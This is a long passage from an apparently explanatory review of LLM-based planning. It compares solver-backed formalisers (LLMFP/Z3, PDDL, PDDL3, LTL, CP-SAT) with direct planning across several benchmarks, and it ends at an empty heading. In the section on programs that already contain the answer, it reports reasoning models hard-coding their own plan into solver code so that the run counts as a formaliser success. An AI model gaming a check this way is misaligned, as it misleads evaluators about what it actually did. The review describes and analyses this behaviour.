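| Task (questions) | LLMFP, GPT-4o | LLMFP, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Direct, o1-preview | Direct, GPT-4o | Direct, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Code, GPT-4o | Code, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
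| Coffee (266) | 64.7 | 80.5 | 25.9 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 17.7 | 59.8 |
| Workforce (231) | 92.2 | 88.7 | 47.6 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 75.8 | 71.9 |
| Facility (165) | 70.7 | 48.2 | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 53.9 | 47.3 |
| Task allocation (50) | 96.0 | 96.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Warehouse (50) | 72.0 | 90.0 | 66.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 42.0 |
| Blocksworld (602) | 96.2 | 93.0 | 88.4 | 41.5 | 43.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mystery Blocksworld (602) | 77.7 | 98.0 | 31.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
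| Movie (21) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 85.7 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gripper (25) | 76.0 | 76.0 | 52.0 | 0.0 | 12.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | 82.8 | 85.6 | 46.7 | 14.6 | 17.3 | 17.3 | 24.6 |

A further baseline, which asks the model to reason before it answers, averages 16.1% with GPT-4o and 22.7% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The abstract in the ICLR 2025 proceedings gives LLMFP averages of 83.7% for GPT-4o and 86.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about one point higher than the averages in the table. Weighting the tasks by their number of questions doesn't explain the gap, since that gives 83.1% and 88.5%. MIT's *Researchers teach LLMs to solve complex planning challenges* gives 39% for the best baseline, while the o1-preview rows average 46.7%. These discrepancies don't change the overall ranking, but small differences deserve little weight. Hao and colleagues also warn on their code page that answers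 sometimes come in different formats, which makes them hard to evaluate directly.

LLMFP's advantage varies by task. On Facility, LLMFP with Claude 3.5 Sonnet is less than one percentage point ahead of the same model writing ordinary code. On Warehouse, LLMFP with GPT-4o solves only three more questions than o1-preview.

The optimal rate is also a strict measure, because a valid plan that is slightly worse than the best one counts as a failure. On Workforce, 92.6% of o1-preview's plans are valid but only 47.6% are optimal. Across the five tasks with many constraints, LLMFP with GPT-4o has an optimal rate of 79.1%, compared with 29.7% for o1-preview, but the gap in valid plans is smaller, at 86.4% to 68.1%. Much of the solver's advantage on these tasks therefore comes from finding the best plan. All of these models date from 2024, and newer direct planners may do better.

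Two further tests help to separate translation from search. Hao and colleagues gave o1-preview the coffee problem as a finished mathematical formulation, and its optimal rate rose only from 25.9% to 34.2%, so understanding the prose wasn't its main difficulty. They also asked the models to write Z3 code directly, without LLMFP's stages. On the five tasks with many constraints, GPT-4o averaged 2.7% this way and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 62.4%, compared with 79.1% and 80.7% under LLMFP. So Claude 3.5 Sonnet could do much of this work from a simple prompt, but on the tasks with sequences, direct Z3 code almost never worked with either model.

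LLMFP cost about $0.14 per question on Coffee, compared with $0.54 for o1-preview. With GPT-4o, LLMFP was faster on average than o1-preview for the tasks with many constraints (53 seconds compared with 76) but slower for those with sequences (73 seconds compared with 41).

### What happens when a stage is missing

Hao and colleagues removed one stage at a time from the GPT-4o version. The table gives the resulting optimal rates in per cent.

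| Task | Full LLMFP | Without definer | Without formulator | Without self-assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 64.7 | 8.6 | 56.4 | 55.3 |
| Workforce | 92.2 | 84.4 | 80.5 | 27.3 |
| Facility | 70.7 | 61.6 | 53.7 | 53.7 |
| Task allocation | 96.0 | 74.0 | 92.0 | 96.0 |
| Warehouse | 72.0 | 90.0 | 2.0 | 54.0 |
| Blocksworld | 96.2 | – | 0.2 | 95.3 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 77.7 | – | 0.0 | 74.4 |
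| Movie | 100.0 | – | 0.0 | 66.7 |
| Gripper | 76.0 | – | 0.0 | 64.0 |

The formulator is essential for sequences of actions, probably because its prompt includes a full example of organising a problem by time step. The definer matters most on Coffee, where several constraints follow from relations between variables.

On Warehouse, removing the definer raised the optimal rate from 72% to 90%. The main failure there was that GPT-4o sometimes replaced the supplied distance function with one that always returned 1. Any two routes with the same number of legs then had the same length, so Z3 could return the longer one. This explains why 96% of LLMFP's Warehouse plans were valid but only 72% were optimal. Hao and colleagues report that the mistake was less frequent without the definer, but don't explain why. They suggest telling the model more firmly to use the supplied function, or adding a program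 that checks whether it has.

Self-assessment made the largest difference on Workforce and none on Task allocation. On Gripper it raised the rate by 12 points, but it was also involved in the main remaining failure. When faulty code produced no plan, the model sometimes concluded that the plan needed more time steps and put a second loop around the first, so the program never finished.

### Questions with two readings

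The questions for Coffee, Workforce and Facility are mostly "what if" questions about an existing plan. Some are ambiguous, such as why the company uses supplier 2 for roastery 2. The benchmark's correct answer is to forbid that shipment and report the new cost, which shows what the company gains from the shipment. But a program could also require the shipment and report that cost. LLMFP's prompts include an instruction to answer "why do" questions by testing the opposite, yet GPT-4o sometimes encoded the wrong case.

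For each of the seven types of coffee question, Hao and colleagues then replaced the formulator's two general examples with one example of that type. The optimal rate rose by 24.2 percentage points on average, with the largest gain on questions about why the company uses a supplier. The model can't reliably work out from the question which reading is scored as correct in the benchmark, but it can learn this from the example. A user who meant the other reading would get a worse answer.

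Workforce has a similar problem. "Can Gu transition from Sun14 to Sun7 for work purposes?" is supposed to mean that Gu must work on the 7th and rest on the 14th. LLMFP sometimes allowed both options, and Z3 chose the cheaper one.

On the Coffee task, the model sometimes left out the link between beans and roasting or between roasting and delivery, even though it was instructed to examine every pair. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that LLMFP needs clear and detailed descriptions. When they had a model reword the Blocksworld descriptions without losing information, LLMFP still solved 46 of 50 questions.

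### SMT or MILP

Hao and colleagues chose Z3 as LLMFP's default solver because it handles both types of task and is free to use, whereas Gurobi, a commercial MILP solver, requires a licence. They also show a version for Gurobi, which keeps the definer and formatter prompts the same and needs only small changes to the other three.

*NLData2Opt* (2026), a benchmark for formulating optimisation problems from text and data, expresses the constraints of a MILP as *Ax* ≥ *b*, where each row is one linear inequality, so logical rules have to be turned into arithmetic. If Gu and Bob can't work on the same day, an SMT encoding can state this directly as `Not(And(gu[d], bob[d]))`. In a MILP, *gu* and *bob* become 0-or-1 variables and the rule becomes *gu* + *bob* ≤ 1. If a plant may close, its shipments can't exceed its capacity times a variable that is 1 if the plant is open and 0 if it is closed.

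These translations are routine for a specialist, but the formaliser can make a mistake in each one. The Warehouse task is even more awkward to translate, because Z3 can treat the number of the next station as an unknown and look up the distance, while a MILP typically needs a separate yes-or-no variable for each possible leg of the route.

A MILP solver can be worth the effort on large numerical problems, where its bounds help it discard many plans at once. Z3 exceeded its 15-minute limit on some of the harder Workforce questions. However, Hao and colleagues show the Gurobi version only on a coffee example, so we can't tell from their results which solver would have given the higher optimal rates.

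The solvers' default settings matter too. The published Gurobi code for the coffee problem doesn't explicitly forbid negative amounts, but Gurobi variables have a lower limit of zero unless the programmer changes it. Whole-number variables in Z3 have no lower limit, so the same omission there would allow plans with negative amounts. The Gurobi code also allows fractions of a unit. This is safe for Coffee because a flow problem with whole-number capacities and demands always has an optimal plan in whole units. It wouldn't be safe for Facility, where each plant must be either open or closed.

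*Not All Problems Are Best Modeled as MILP* (2026) proposes a method in which the language model fills in a standard template for the type of problem, and a program then sends the problem to whichever solver suits it.

### Accuracy on other text-to-optimisation benchmarks

Other researchers work only on MILP. *OptiMind* (2025) describes small language models that turn a complete problem description into Python code for a solver such as Gurobi. The paper reports that strong models reach only 20–50% accuracy on the harder benchmarks, well below LLMFP's averages on its nine tasks. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, partly because many of LLMFP's questions are variations on a single scenario. Faults in the benchmarks also cause some of the low scores. The OptiMind researchers collected hints from the models' typical errors, then used them to repair problems and work out the correct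 answers again.

*Grammar-Aware Literate Generative Mathematical Programming with Compiler-in-the-Loop* (2026) presents SyntAGM, which uses a compiler to check the optimisation models it writes. SyntAGM had the highest accuracy of the systems compared on two public benchmarks, NL4Opt and ReSocratic, and took less time than the strongest system that used several cooperating language models. In repeated runs on 15 problems, some failures arose because the text was ambiguous about which variables had to be whole numbers. A compiler can't detect a wrong choice here because the code is valid either way.

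Many of these benchmarks also don't test the hardest part of the coffee problem, which is identifying constraints that the text doesn't state. For *A²utoLPBench* (2026), a language model writes the problem texts from finished linear programs and is strictly instructed to include every coefficient and limit. A high score on such texts shows that a formaliser can translate stated constraints, but not that it would account for the beans if the text didn't mention them.

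## Planning languages: PDDL, temporal logic and schedules

Encoding Blocksworld, the robot-arm puzzle, for Z3 took extra rules for the starting state and for facts that stay the same. PDDL has these rules built in. A planner treats any fact missing from the starting state as false, and an action changes only the facts listed in its effects. The language model therefore has less to write, but PDDL is much rarer than Python.

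### The domain file and the problem file

A PDDL encoding consists of two files. The *domain file* defines the actions and the predicates, which are the kinds of fact that can be true or false. The *problem file* lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. In Blocksworld, the domain file includes an action for putting one block on another:

```
(:action stack
  :parameters (?top ?base)
  :precondition (and (holding ?top) (clear ?base))
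  :effect (and (on ?top ?base) (clear ?top) (arm-empty)
               (not (holding ?top)) (not (clear ?base))))
```

The names with question marks are variables, so this schema covers every pair of blocks. Before the action, the arm must hold the first block, and the second must have nothing on top of it. Afterwards, the first block sits on the second and the arm is empty.

If red sits on blue and yellow stands beside them, the problem file could contain this:

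```
(:objects red blue yellow)
(:init (on-table blue) (on red blue) (clear red)
       (on-table yellow) (clear yellow) (arm-empty))
(:goal (on blue red))
```

The planner finds four actions: take red off blue, put it on the table, pick up blue and stack it on red.

A mistake in the domain file can spoil the plans for every problem that uses it, while a mistake in the problem file spoils only one. Suppose the model leaves out the precondition `(clear ?base)`. If someone asks for yellow on blue when red is already on blue, the planner can pick up yellow and put it on blue without moving red. This plan takes two actions and a correct one takes four, so a planner that looks for the shortest plan will return the impossible one. The same error can occur in any problem where the destination is occupied.

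### Leaving the domain to people

Many systems avoid this risk by having people write the domain file. LLM+P (Liu et al., 2023) is an early example, and *CaStL* (Guo, Kingston and Kavraki, 2024) reuses its method for robots. The language model receives the finished domain file, a description of the surroundings and a few examples from the same domain, and writes only the problem file.

*TRIP-PAL* (de la Rosa, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2024), which plans sightseeing trips, leaves the language model even less to formalise. GPT-4 lists the sights in a city, scores each one for popularity from 1 to 10 and estimates how long a visit takes. Ordinary code turns this data into a problem file, and the PDDL planner Fast Downward finds the best one-day tour. The domain file is the same for every city. Its "visit" action requires the traveller to be at the sight and moves the clock forward by the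 length of the visit. Time is divided into 15-minute slots, each represented as an object, so the planner needs no arithmetic.

One day is usually too short for all the sights, so the domain also has an action that skips a sight for a penalty. The planner minimises cost, so the code gives a sight with a popularity score of *u* a visiting cost of 11 − *u*. If skipping a sight costs 11, the total for ten sights is 110 minus the combined popularity of those visited, so minimising cost maximises combined popularity. A much higher penalty would favour seeing more sights, even if they were less popular.

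De la Rosa and colleagues compared TRIP-PAL with GPT-4 as a direct planner on 100 eight-hour tours in 20 cities. Only 14 of GPT-4's plans were valid. Of the 86 invalid plans, 81 cut at least one visit short. Some cuts were unreasonable (15 minutes for the Toronto Islands instead of three hours) and others were harmless (an hour and a half at the Tower of London instead of two). Even when the researchers ignored such violations, TRIP-PAL's tours had the higher total popularity in 79 of the 100 cases.

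The planner guarantees that a tour fits the data, but GPT-4 estimated the visiting times and a program generated the travel times at random. The travellers' only requirements were a city and a number of hours, so the experiment hardly tests translation.

### One constraint in four languages

A fixed domain file isn't enough when someone adds a rule it doesn't cover. In the text game CoinCollector, the player walks through a house to find a coin. Suppose the player starts in the kitchen, with a corridor to the west and the pantry, where the coin is, to the east. The plan has two actions: go east and take the coin. If the player must visit the corridor before the pantry, the plan grows to four actions, and the encoding needs a new constraint.

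| Language | How to encode "corridor before pantry" |
|---|---|
| PDDL | invent a fact `corridor-seen`, make it an effect of entering the corridor and a precondition of entering the pantry |
| PDDL3 | `(sometime-before (at pantry) (at corridor))` |
| LTL | `(!pantry) U corridor` |
| SMT | for every step *t*: `Implies(at[pantry, t], Or([at[corridor, k] for k in range(t)]))` |

PDDL3 extends PDDL with a section for constraints on the whole plan. Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes sequences of states with operators such as G (always), F (eventually), X (in the next state) and U (until). The LTL formula here means the player stays out of the pantry until reaching the corridor. Plain PDDL can't refer to earlier states, so the model has to define a new fact that records the visit and add it to the actions. One sentence from the user can therefore require a change to the domain file.

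### Adding one sentence to a familiar puzzle

*Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (Huang, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) introduces CoPE, a benchmark that tests how well models handle such sentences. It adds a constraint, averaging 16 words, to each of 100 Blocksworld problems with 2 to 15 blocks and 100 CoinCollector problems with 3 to 11 rooms. The table shows how each of the four kinds of constraint would change the plan for reversing red and blue.

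| Kind | Example | New plan |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | all three blocks start on the table | pick up blue, stack it on red |
| Goal | all three blocks should end on the table | take red off blue, put it down |
| Action | after moving red, move yellow immediately | as before, but pick up yellow and put it down before moving blue |
| State | no stack may ever exceed one block | none exists |

The initial and goal constraints in these examples are corrections, because they replace part of the original description. The other two constraints restrict how the arm may reach the goal.

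As a formaliser, the model received only the names and parameters of the actions and wrote the whole encoding, including the domain. A program then checked each plan against PDDL files the researchers wrote by hand. A plan can pass this check by luck even if the encoding is wrong, but Huang and colleagues found no such case in a sample of 20.

The next table gives the percentage of correct plans without and with constraints for two of the seven models or model settings. In these runs, the formaliser wrote the encoding in a single attempt and could not fix errors.

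| Output | Gemini-3-Flash, Blocksworld | Gemini-3-Flash, CoinCollector | DeepSeek-R1, Blocksworld | DeepSeek-R1, CoinCollector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan (no solver) | 98 → 59 | 93 → 57 | 91 → 54 | 89 → 49 |
| PDDL | 97 → 60 | 90 → 52 | 69 → 40 | 65 → 26 |
| PDDL3 | 95 → 58 | 93 → 48 | 61 → 29 | 54 → 21 |
| SMT (Z3) | 42 → 24 | 75 → 40 | 2 → 0 | 45 → 23 |
| LTL | – | 97 → 36 | – | 100 → 44 |

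Adding one sentence often cut correctness by about half. Huang and colleagues report a loss of around 30% for Gemini-3-Flash, the strongest model, but its loss across the two domains ranged from 17 to 61 percentage points, depending on the language and the method.

LTL had the largest drop for both models, even though its test left out initial constraints. The test omitted them because an LTL encoding joins all its formulas with "and", so a new starting state would contradict the old one instead of replacing it.

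Direct planners did better overall, but formalisers had the best results with constraints. On Blocksworld, Gemini-3-Flash reached 76% when it wrote PDDL without the constraint, edited it to add the constraint, and could revise the code up to three times in response to error messages. It reached 59% as a direct planner. But editing lowered the CoinCollector result for DeepSeek-V3.2 in non-thinking mode from 30% to 26%.

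### Fifty blocks and meaningless names

Huang and colleagues also built a set of Blocksworld problems with 50 blocks each, and another set in which placeholders such as "action3" and "object1" replace all the names. A model that has merely memorised Blocksworld should do worse with the new names. The table again gives the percentage of correct plans without and with constraints.

| Model | 50 blocks, direct | 50 blocks, PDDL | Renamed, direct | Renamed, PDDL |
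|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 97 → 42 | 72 → 29 | 88 → 25 | 100 → 31 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44 → 31 | 48 → 13 | 24 → 15 | 78 → 20 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (thinking) | 68 → 25 | 29 → 18 | 33 → 12 | 100 → 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (non-thinking) | 4 → 2 | 48 → 11 | 1 → 1 | 99 → 19 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that formalisers handle 50 blocks better than direct planners when there are no constraints. This holds for DeepSeek-R1 and for DeepSeek-V3.2 in non-thinking mode, but Gemini-3-Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode did much better as direct planners. A description grows more slowly than the search, but at 50 blocks it is already long enough for a model to get wrong.

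With the new names, all four models did worse as direct planners, which suggests they rely partly on memory. As formalisers without constraints, most did as well as before or better. Some gains were suspiciously large. Qwen2.5-32B, a small model, went from 4% to 89%. New names alone shouldn't make the task easier, so the renamed descriptions are probably also closer to PDDL in form.

Adding constraints removed most of this advantage. Gemini-3-Flash fell from 100% to 31%, or to 55% when it edited its first version. The models could apparently copy a set of meaningless rules into PDDL, but adding a rule of their own was much harder.

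### Why PDDL did better than SMT and PDDL3

Huang and colleagues suggest that PDDL beats SMT because it matches the planning problem more closely. This explanation fits Blocksworld, where a model writing Z3 code has to track every block at every step. LLMFP solved most Blocksworld questions through Z3, but it had a full example and a hand-written function for unchanged facts.

In CoinCollector, where the player's position is nearly all a planner has to track, PDDL's lead is much smaller. When the models wrote the encoding in one go and could then revise their code, five of the seven did better with SMT than with PDDL on the constrained problems. DeepSeek-R1, for example, reached 39% with SMT and 34% with PDDL.

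The result for PDDL3 is more surprising, because its designers added the constraint section for this purpose. Huang and colleagues had expected PDDL3 to do well on state constraints, but it did worst on these. They point to more syntax and compilation errors, which they think occur because PDDL3 is even rarer than PDDL in the models' training data. Guo and colleagues give a similar reason for avoiding PDDL3, and add that few solvers support it well.

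The part about syntax errors has some support in the data, because revision, which mainly fixes errors that stop the code from running, narrowed or reversed the gap for several models. With revision, Gemini-3-Flash scored 62% with PDDL3 and 53% with PDDL on constrained CoinCollector problems. The part about training data remains a hypothesis, since neither paper measures how much PDDL3 the models had seen. Other possible reasons are that PDDL3's constraint section can't express some of the benchmark's rules, including those about actions, and that the DeepSeek runs with PDDL3 may have used newer model versions than the other runs.

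Guo and colleagues avoid PDDL3 by splitting the request between two languages. GPT-4o writes the goal in a PDDL problem file and the other constraints in a Python script, which adds them to a planner based on an SMT solver. Before writing either file, the model resolves vague references, so that "the room with the largest bed" becomes a room number, and sorts the constraints by kind. In a simulated house with locked rooms, a robot had to visit rooms in a certain order and avoid others. The system found a correct plan in 73% of trials, compared with 27% when the model skipped the preparatory steps, but each version had only 11 trials.

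They also compared Python with JSON, a plain data format. A rule against touching certain blocks applies to two actions, picking up and unstacking, and to every table. A short Python loop can cover all these cases, but in JSON the model has to list each one. In a Blocksworld setting with many such constraints, Python scripts led to a correct plan in 36% of trials and JSON in none.

### Actions that take time and overlap

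In all these puzzles, each action finishes before the next begins. When actions can overlap, as when a cook sifts flour while the oven heats, the plan also needs start times, and its quality depends on the *makespan*, the total time from the first start to the last finish. In *Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026) compare encoding such tasks in PDDL2.1, a version of PDDL whose actions have durations, with encoding them for CP-SAT, a constraint solver from Google that works with whole numbers and is well suited to scheduling.

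One of their tasks is to bake a chocolate cake:

| Step | Minutes | Must wait for |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Whisk flour, cocoa and sugar | 5 | step 3 |
| 2. Preheat the oven | 15 | – |
| 3. Sift dry ingredients | 3 | – |
| 4. Grease the pans | 2 | step 2 |
| 5. Mix wet ingredients and bake | 45 | step 1 |

If any number of steps can run at once, the makespan is the length of the longest chain of dependent steps. Here that is 3 + 5 + 45 = 53 minutes, and the 17 minutes for the oven and the pans fall within that time.

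For CP-SAT, the model lists the steps with their durations, and the ordering constraints as pairs such as "step 3 before step 1". In PDDL2.1, the same constraint requires a fact meaning that step 3 is done, which the model must add to the effects of step 3 and the preconditions of step 1. The goal must also include such a fact for every step, and the model has to keep all these entries consistent.

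GPT-5-mini's PDDL for the cake also made baking wait for the oven and the pans, which raised the makespan to 17 + 45 = 62 minutes. The benchmark counts this as a mistake because these constraints weren't in the request, although most cooks would follow them.

The main test has 600 tasks with 5 to 100 steps, 50 of each size. Zhang and colleagues generated the dependencies at random and had Gemini 3 Flash turn them into realistic descriptions. A plan counts as correct only if it respects all the dependencies and has the shortest possible makespan. The percentages below are averages over four models.

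| Steps | Direct planner | PDDL2.1 | CP-SAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 96 | 13 | 93 |
| 10 | 83 | 12 | 99 |
| 20 | 70 | 8 | 99 |
| 50 | 19 | 6 | 97 |
| 100 | 5 | 0 | 83 |

The 83% at 100 steps is low mostly because GPT-5-mini reached only 41%, while the other three models scored between 94% and 100%. Direct planners also varied. Qwen3.6 35B solved 20% of the largest tasks, and the others solved none.

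The gap between the two formalisers looks very large, but differences in the prompts may account for part of it. The CP-SAT prompt gives the model the number of steps and instructs it to add a dependency only if the text states one. The PDDL2.1 prompt instructs the model to identify what must finish before each step can start, which encourages it to add the extra rule about the oven.

The scoring may also be too harsh on PDDL. Zhang and colleagues report that nearly all the PDDL encodings had incomplete goals, but the goal in their published example requires all five steps, just under a different predicate name. PDDL2.1 still scored far below CP-SAT (45% against 98%) on the looser measure of whether the makespan was correct.

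A control experiment makes the cause clearer. The model first extracted a neutral list of steps, durations and dependencies, and a program converted it into either language. The averages cover five sizes from 10 to 100 steps.

| Who writes the encoding | PDDL2.1 | CP-SAT |
|---|---|---|
| The model, directly from the text | 0.1% | 83.4% |
| A program, from the model's list | 79.3% | 92.8% |
| A program, from a correct list | 83.9% | 100.0% |

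The models could extract most of the information, and the PDDL planner could solve most of the tasks, so the main problem was writing the PDDL files. Results can also vary widely between runs. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote CP-SAT input directly, it averaged 48% in the control and 97% in the main test.

Zhang and colleagues then added limited equipment and several robots in 140 kitchen tasks. A direct planner based on Gemini 3 Flash, for instance, started frying potatoes while a fish occupied the only fryer. CP-SAT averaged 98.8% on these tasks, compared with 51.1% for PDDL2.1 and 39.8% for direct planning.

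When new orders or other changes arrived during cooking and the model had to rewrite the encoding each time, CP-SAT fell to 46.1%, direct planning to 23.9% and PDDL2.1 to 0.7%. In one case, mashing had to wait for a potato that was already boiling. GPT-5-mini wrote this as a dependency on the boiling step, but the new encoding contained only steps that hadn't started yet, so the program rejected it. CP-SAT's average rose to 84.5% when a program locked in everything that was finished or under way and the model wrote only the changes.

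### Choosing a language

The structure of the task matters most. A list of steps with durations and dependencies is already close to what CP-SAT needs, but this format fails when an action depends on many details of the current situation. Zhang and colleagues also tested Robotouille, an older kitchen benchmark in which the robot must walk to the right table with an empty hand before it can pick anything up. CP-SAT solved none of its ten tasks because the encodings didn't track where the robot was or what it held. PDDL2.1 was the only approach with any success, at 17.5%. Zhang and colleagues left most of these details out of their own kitchen tasks, which partly explains CP-SAT's near-perfect score there. LTL has an even narrower range, and Huang and colleagues consider it suitable only for domains with simple actions, such as moving between rooms.

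The next factor is the model's familiarity with the syntax, though examples in the prompt can partly make up for unfamiliarity. In one kitchen setting, on problems that ruled out certain ingredients or trays, Guo and colleagues' system solved 91% when the prompt had kitchen examples but only 18% when the examples came from Blocksworld.

A program can also handle the syntax. In *Integrating the Unified Planning Framework via MCP with Large Language Models*, Saraiva and Kirste have the model build the problem step by step through tool calls that declare elements such as objects, starting facts and goals. The planning software stores the current version of the problem and rejects any call that doesn't fit the domain, such as one that sets a goal about an object that doesn't exist. The model can then correct that call without rewriting the rest of the problem.

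Saraiva and Kirste tested two open-weight models on 2,550 problems from Blocksworld and two transport-like domains. The largest problems had more than 350 declarations. The models formalised 98–100% of the problems correctly, but they were given the domain, and the descriptions followed fixed templates, with no added constraints like those in CoPE. The software can reject a malformed entry, but it would accept "red is on yellow" even if the user had written "blue".

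A language that suits the task well can then be ruled out because its solver is too slow. TRIP-PAL's planner needed less than a second for about ten sights. With 18 sights in Rome, the system took up to 800 seconds longer than GPT-4 alone, because the planner had to prove that no better tour existed. Huang and colleagues avoided this delay by using a planner that accepts any valid plan.

An SMT encoding also grows with the maximum length of the plan. Huang and colleagues' prompt for Z3 code allowed 100 steps. With 50 blocks, tracking which block is on which would alone take about 250,000 variables (50 × 50 × 100). Moving a block takes two actions, so 100 steps allow only 50 moves, and a problem in which some blocks have to move twice can need more. This may be one reason why SMT scored close to zero on the 50-block problems.

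## Solver-backed planning compared with direct planning by the model

Most of the models that planned directly in the travel and supply-chain tests were from 2024. Newer reasoning models can try and discard partial plans before they answer, which is the kind of search a solver was meant to do for them. In the CoPE tests, Gemini-3-Flash did about as well when it wrote plans directly as when it wrote PDDL. A solver may therefore help today's models less than it helped GPT-4.

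### Four tasks, three kinds of output

Amonkar and colleagues compared the approaches on calendar scheduling, trip planning, meeting planning (seeing as many friends as possible in one day) and logic grid puzzles. The puzzles come from the ZebraLogic benchmark and the other tasks from Natural Plan. For each task, they drew 100 of 1,000 problems at random and formalized all the constraints by hand, so they could accept any plan that met them.

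One sample trip lasts seven days, with four days in Madrid, three in Dublin and two in Tallinn, where the traveller has a workshop on days 6 and 7. Direct flights link Madrid with Dublin and Dublin with Tallinn. The stays add up to nine days because each flight day counts for both cities. The only solution is Madrid on days 1–4, Dublin on days 4–6 and Tallinn on days 6–7. A model that writes code for the solver has to encode this double counting. If its code requires the stays to add up to seven days, no plan satisfies the constraints.

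Four of the six models were reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-32B, o3-mini-high and GPT-5) and two were not (DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-32B). Each model wrote a plan, an ordinary Python program and a program for Z3. The prompt had one example of the answer format but no example code. If a program crashed or found no plan, the model could rewrite it up to five times.

In Amonkar and colleagues' results, writing the plan directly worked better than writing code in 12 of the 16 pairings of a reasoning model with a task, and in 4 of the 8 pairings with other models. The total is 16 of 24, but their abstract gives 15. They also report that Python beat Z3 code in 15 of 24 pairings, so the abstract may use that figure by mistake. Direct planning always did better on trip planning, but DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 did better with code on meeting planning. Qwen2.5, the weakest model, also did better with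 code.

The number of wins doesn't show how large they were, and with 100 problems per task, a lead of a few percentage points could be chance. Only the Z3 runs are solver-backed in the strict sense. Python usually did better than Z3, so Z3 alone would probably have lost to direct planning more often.

Amonkar and colleagues kept their prompts bare because they wanted to test general ability. They left out purpose-built pipelines such as LLMFP, whose stages had greatly improved GPT-4o's results. Their result is strong evidence against simply asking a reasoning model for Z3 code, but much weaker evidence about a system with worked examples and tested templates.

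### More constraints, more wrong plans

In theory, formalisers should handle large problems better, because a problem's description grows much more slowly than the search for its solution. To test this, Amonkar and colleagues sorted the problems by their number of constraints. They left out calendar scheduling, which was easy for all the models.

Both direct planners and formalisers got much worse as the constraints increased. Even with Python and revision, formalisers in 10 of 12 pairings succeeded less than half as often on the most constrained fifth of the problems as on the least constrained fifth.

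Occasional mistakes in translation could produce such a decline even when no search is involved. If a model has an independent 98% chance of translating each constraint correctly, it has an 82% chance of getting all of them right when there are 10, but only a 45% chance when there are 40.

Amonkar and colleagues examined 80 faulty programs written by Qwen3 and GPT-5, five for each combination of model, task and code type. Most of the programs, including 95% of Qwen3's, contained a constraint with the wrong content, such as a start time used as an end time. Missing constraints and misused solvers were much rarer. In their conclusion, the researchers name missing constraints as a main cause of errors, but their count doesn't support that.

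Revision fixed most crashes and many cases without a plan. It couldn't fix a wrong plan, because the program ran normally and the model received no error message.

### Programs that already contain the answer

The reasoning models usually generated fewer reasoning tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) when they wrote code than when they planned directly. The exception was Qwen3 on the logic puzzles. Writing Python also took fewer tokens than writing Z3 code.

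However, much of that reasoning had little to do with code. Amonkar and colleagues labelled 160 reasoning texts by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 and found that less than 75% of Qwen3's and less than 50% of DeepSeek-R1's were mainly about programming. In many of the others, the model tried to solve the problem itself before writing the program, which took more than 1.5 times as many tokens.

Sometimes the model then put its own answer into the program. For the sample trip, with the order of the cities already settled, the difference would look like this:

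```
# constraints that a solver can work with
s.add(fly1 == 4)               # Madrid: days 1 to fly1
s.add(fly2 - fly1 + 1 == 3)    # Dublin: both flight days count
s.add(7 - fly2 + 1 == 2)       # Tallinn: fly2 to day 7

# a hard-coded answer
print("Madrid 1-4, Dublin 4-6, Tallinn 6-7")
```

The last line runs without error and prints a correct plan, so it counts as a success for the formaliser, even though the model did all the planning. If the traveller wants one more day in Dublin, the program can't recalculate the plan, and a reader can't check which constraints the plan satisfies. Some of the measured success of formalisers may therefore come from direct planning. Amonkar and colleagues suspect that training causes this habit by rewarding models for reaching solutions rather than for describing problems.

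### Blocksworld with up to 100 blocks

*Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger advantage for formalisers. The two papers share an author, Li Zhang of Drexel University, so the difference is unlikely to reflect a rivalry between research groups.

Jiang and colleagues built 200 Blocksworld problems with 5 to 100 blocks. As direct planners, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B all fell to 20% or less at 30 blocks. As a formaliser, Gemini 3 Flash stayed at 100% up to 100 blocks. In the same role, Qwen2.5-Coder, a much older model without special training in reasoning, stayed above 70% up to 80 blocks and then dropped to 30% at 100.

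Qwen's errors were mostly extra facts in the starting state and missing goals. When it received the description one sentence at a time and wrote one line of PDDL for each sentence, its score on problems with 100 blocks rose from 30% to 100%.

The formaliser had an easier test than the direct planner. It received a finished domain file and wrote only the problem file. The PDDL planner also ran out of time on large problems, so Jiang and colleagues counted a problem as solved if the problem file exactly matched a reference file. The 100% therefore measures how accurately the model translated the problems. Matching files is a reasonable shortcut in Blocksworld, where a plan always exists and can be found by putting every block on the table and then building the new stacks. But in a tightly constrained schedule, a correct encoding may still be too hard for the solver.

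The weak results for direct planning also conflict with those in CoPE, where Gemini-3-Flash solved 97% of 50-block problems without a solver. The two sets contain different problems, but it isn't clear why that would change the results so much.

Jiang and colleagues then made the descriptions much shorter than the PDDL, using sentences such as "all even-numbered blocks are in one stack", which can stand for thousands of facts. They wrote 270 such problems in Blocksworld and three other domains, which involve lifts, deliveries and sandwiches for children. Direct planners solved almost none. Formalisers often got worse too, although the strong models coped with larger problems. With 300 children to serve, Gemini 3 Flash still reached 80% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 90%, but with 1,000 neither could finish.

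In these cases, it helped to have the model write a Python program that generates the PDDL file. For example, a loop over the even numbers is as short for 10,000 blocks as for ten. This method did better than the ordinary formaliser, which writes the PDDL directly, in nearly all domains, especially on larger problems. On complex sandwich and lift problems, the ordinary formaliser used between 1.5 and almost 4 times as many reasoning tokens as the program-writing method.

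### Why more blocks did less harm than more constraints

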